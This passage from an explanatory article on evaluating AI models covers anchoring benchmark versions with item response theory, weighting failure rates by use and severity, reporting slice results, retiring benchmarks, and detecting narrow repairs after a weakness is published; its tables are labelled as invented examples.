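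Anchors can also leak into training data. Suppose all the anchors have a difficulty of 2.5, so that model A, with an ability of 2.9, should pass 60% of them. If A saw them in training and passes 80%, its estimated ability rises to 3.9. A model with that ability should pass 65% of the new items, but A passes 40%, and this mismatch is a warning sign. If every model used for the link had gained as much from seeing the anchors, the mismatch would not show, because the new items' difficulties would be estimated from the inflated abilities. The new items would seem one unit harder than they are, and later models would seem one unit more able. Keeping anchors private helps prevent this, even though private benchmarks looked about as saturated as public ones.

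Anchors that every model passes are nearly useless because their results fit a difficulty of −3 about as well as one of −30. The information an item gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. It is greatest when P is 50%. If discrimination is equal, about 25 items that a model passes 99% of the time give as much information as one item that it passes half the time.

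Most items on a saturated benchmark are easy, so its makers have to look for anchors among those that models sometimes fail. They should estimate the anchors' difficulty from fresh runs, because some of the failures used to choose them will have happened by chance. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that even a good set may contain too few informative items for later, stronger models. It proposes generating new items near the limit of such a model's ability and adding them to the existing scale.

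Some items favour one model family over others of equal overall ability. Li cites a 2026 study by Hansol Lee and colleagues that compared descendants of Llama and Qwen with the same total score. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items strongly favoured one family or the other. Lee's team could turn a near tie into a gap of 6 to 11 points in either direction by sorting new questions on two features that predicted which family a question would favour. If the anchors favour Llama, the link will overrate every Llama model.

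*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links English tests to their translations using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. Evaluators could choose anchors for different model families the same way. Dropping the other items may change the mix of subjects, however. Zheng and Yang correct for this in their re-scored benchmarks by weighting the items they keep. If only 20 of a group's 100 items remain, each counts five times.

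The link also needs enough models to estimate the items' parameters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. The fitting methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unusually distributed, for example in clusters. This matters especially for follow-up versions because scores typically bunch together at a plateau.

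Linking makes least sense when the new version tests a different skill. MMLU-Pro changed the answer options and the amount of reasoning required as well as the selection of questions, so Costa does not treat it as a new form of MMLU. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows why one scale can fail. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both, so the paper uses four numbers.

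A single item can require several skills. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) describes a question about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi, which tests for age bias but also requires the model to keep track of who is who. When a new version adds a skill, its makers should link only the part that tests the old skills, such as the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

### From slice results to failures in use

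A linked score shows how models compare on a benchmark's items, but users ask a different mix of questions. If evaluators know what share of use each slice represents, they can estimate how often users will see a failure:

expected failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where w is a slice's share of use and f is its failure rate. The slices have to cover all use without overlapping. The table gives an invented example for a hospital assistant.

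| Slice | Share of use | Failure rate | Adds to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting drug doses | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4 points |
| Summarising patient notes | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Everything else | 49.5% | 2% | 1.0 points |

The total failure rate is 3.9%. The model does very badly on dose conversions, but eliminating those failures would lower the total by only 0.4 percentage points, while halving the failures on patient notes would lower it by 1.25.

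The failure rates should come from random items within each slice, not from a search or a filter. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from common slices. With 200 items on patient notes, the standard error of the 5% rate is 1.5 points, which adds 0.8 points of uncertainty to the total. With only 40 items on dose conversions, the standard error of the 80% rate is 6.3 points, but this adds just 0.03 points.

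A benchmark may also leave out part of what users do. Li shows how far apart two models would have to be on the missing part to change which one is better overall. Suppose a benchmark covers 80% of use and model A leads model B by 2 points on it. B is better overall only if it leads by more than 8 points on the other 20%, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. If B could plausibly be that far ahead, the evaluator needs items on the missing part before choosing between them.

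### Rare failures with a high cost

Counting failures gives the same weight to a clumsy summary and a tenfold overdose. To account for severity, an evaluator multiplies each term in the sum by c, the average severity of a failure in that slice.

In 10,000 requests, the hospital assistant makes about 250 mistakes summarizing patient notes and 40 converting doses. If fixing a bad summary costs $2 of staff time and a wrong dose costs $1,000, the summaries cost $500 and the doses cost $40,000. Even if staff catch 95% of the wrong doses at no cost, the remaining two cost $2,000. Dose conversions are the more urgent problem, although they account for a tenth of the failures.

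The costs are usually guesses, so it's worth checking whether the order of priorities stays the same if a cost is ten times higher or lower. For some harms, setting a maximum failure rate for the slice may make more sense than putting a price on the harm.

Verifying such a limit can take many items. If a model answers 300 dose conversions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. If a million requests included 5,000 dose conversions, that rate would mean up to 50 wrong doses.

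### What a follow-up version should report

For each slice, the makers should publish the number of items, the accuracy with a confidence interval, and the share of items the model gets right on every attempt. They should publish the same figures for control items, such as a random sample of the old version, to show whether models have become worse elsewhere. The next table is an invented report for one model, with four attempts per item.

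| Slice | Items | Accuracy (95% interval) | All four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping objects | 200 | 60% (53–67%) | 48% |
| Unit conversions | 200 | 88% (83–92%) | 80% |
| Control items | 300 | 95% (92–97%) | 91% |

The intervals treat the item, not the attempt, as the unit, because a model often repeats its mistakes.

An overall score also needs stated weights. If each weak slice counts for a quarter and the controls for half, this model scores 84.5%. If the weak slices count for 10% each and the controls for 80%, it scores 90.8%. Either choice may be reasonable, but the makers should choose before they see the results, and they should publish the slice scores so that others can apply their own weights.

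### Versions and retirement

Artificial Analysis provides a good example of how to label versions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests that make up version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, with each test's weight, its number of questions and runs, and whether it is private. It puts older tests in a separate legacy list, and four of them have a successor in the current index.

| Legacy test | Current test | Items | Runs per item | Weight in the index |
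|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Other legacy tests, such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, have no direct successor in the index. A score on "Terminal-Bench" means little without the version number, and the same model's index score can change between versions. The repeated runs reduce the noise between attempts, but they can't remove the uncertainty from having only 40 or 66 items.

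A new benchmark should also come with a rule for when to retire it, so that its makers don't drop it just because a favoured model has fallen behind. They might remove it from the main score after two consecutive checks in which the top five models are statistically tied and the best is within two points of the audited ceiling.

Makers can also set a rule for retiring single items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) measures an item's headroom as the slope of its curve at the best model's ability. In the simple formula above, that slope is aP(1 − P). If a is 1, the headroom is 0.25 when the best model has a 50% chance of passing and 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. The headroom is also 0.01 when the chance is 1%, so a rule based on headroom alone would discard the hardest items along with the solved ones. Retired items can still serve as controls, and the best of them as anchors for the next version.

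### Narrow repairs after publication

Once evaluators publish a blind spot, developers can train on it. That is often why evaluators publish it, but a higher score afterwards may reflect a narrow repair. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note that routine training, deliberate fine-tuning and accidental exposure to test data can all change a model's benchmark results. Readers cannot tell from the published score alone which of these caused a change.

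To tell them apart, an evaluator can write a large set of items on the weakness, split it at random into halves that are about equally hard, and publish only one. The evaluator also needs items on related skills and some controls. The table shows invented failure rates for a model that miscounted partly hidden objects and three possible results for its successor.

| Items | Old model | Successor memorised the published items | Successor learned only this task | Successor learned to handle hidden objects |
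|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published counting pictures | 40% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Unpublished counting pictures | 40% | 38% | 10% | 10% |
| Partly covered signs and tangled cables | 40% | 39% | 38% | 15% |
| Controls | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With 200 items in each row, a change of about 10 points is statistically significant when the failure rate starts at 40%. New models tend to improve at everything, so some of the gain on related skills may not come from the repair. The evaluator can estimate that part of the gain from the successor's linked ability, which gives an expected failure rate for each row.

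There seems to be little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how well targeted repairs generalise. The closest is a study of ordinary model updates. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of successive models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten attempts per question. Scores rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

These small gains hid much larger changes in both directions. Cacioli excluded questions that were too easy or too hard to show a change. Llama improved on 34% of the remaining questions and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. The study shows that a higher overall score can come with new weaknesses, which is a good reason to include controls from many subjects. It doesn't show that training on one weakness caused losses elsewhere, since both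 updates changed many things at once.

Comparing single attempts would have missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. An evaluator checking a repair should therefore give both models several attempts at every question.
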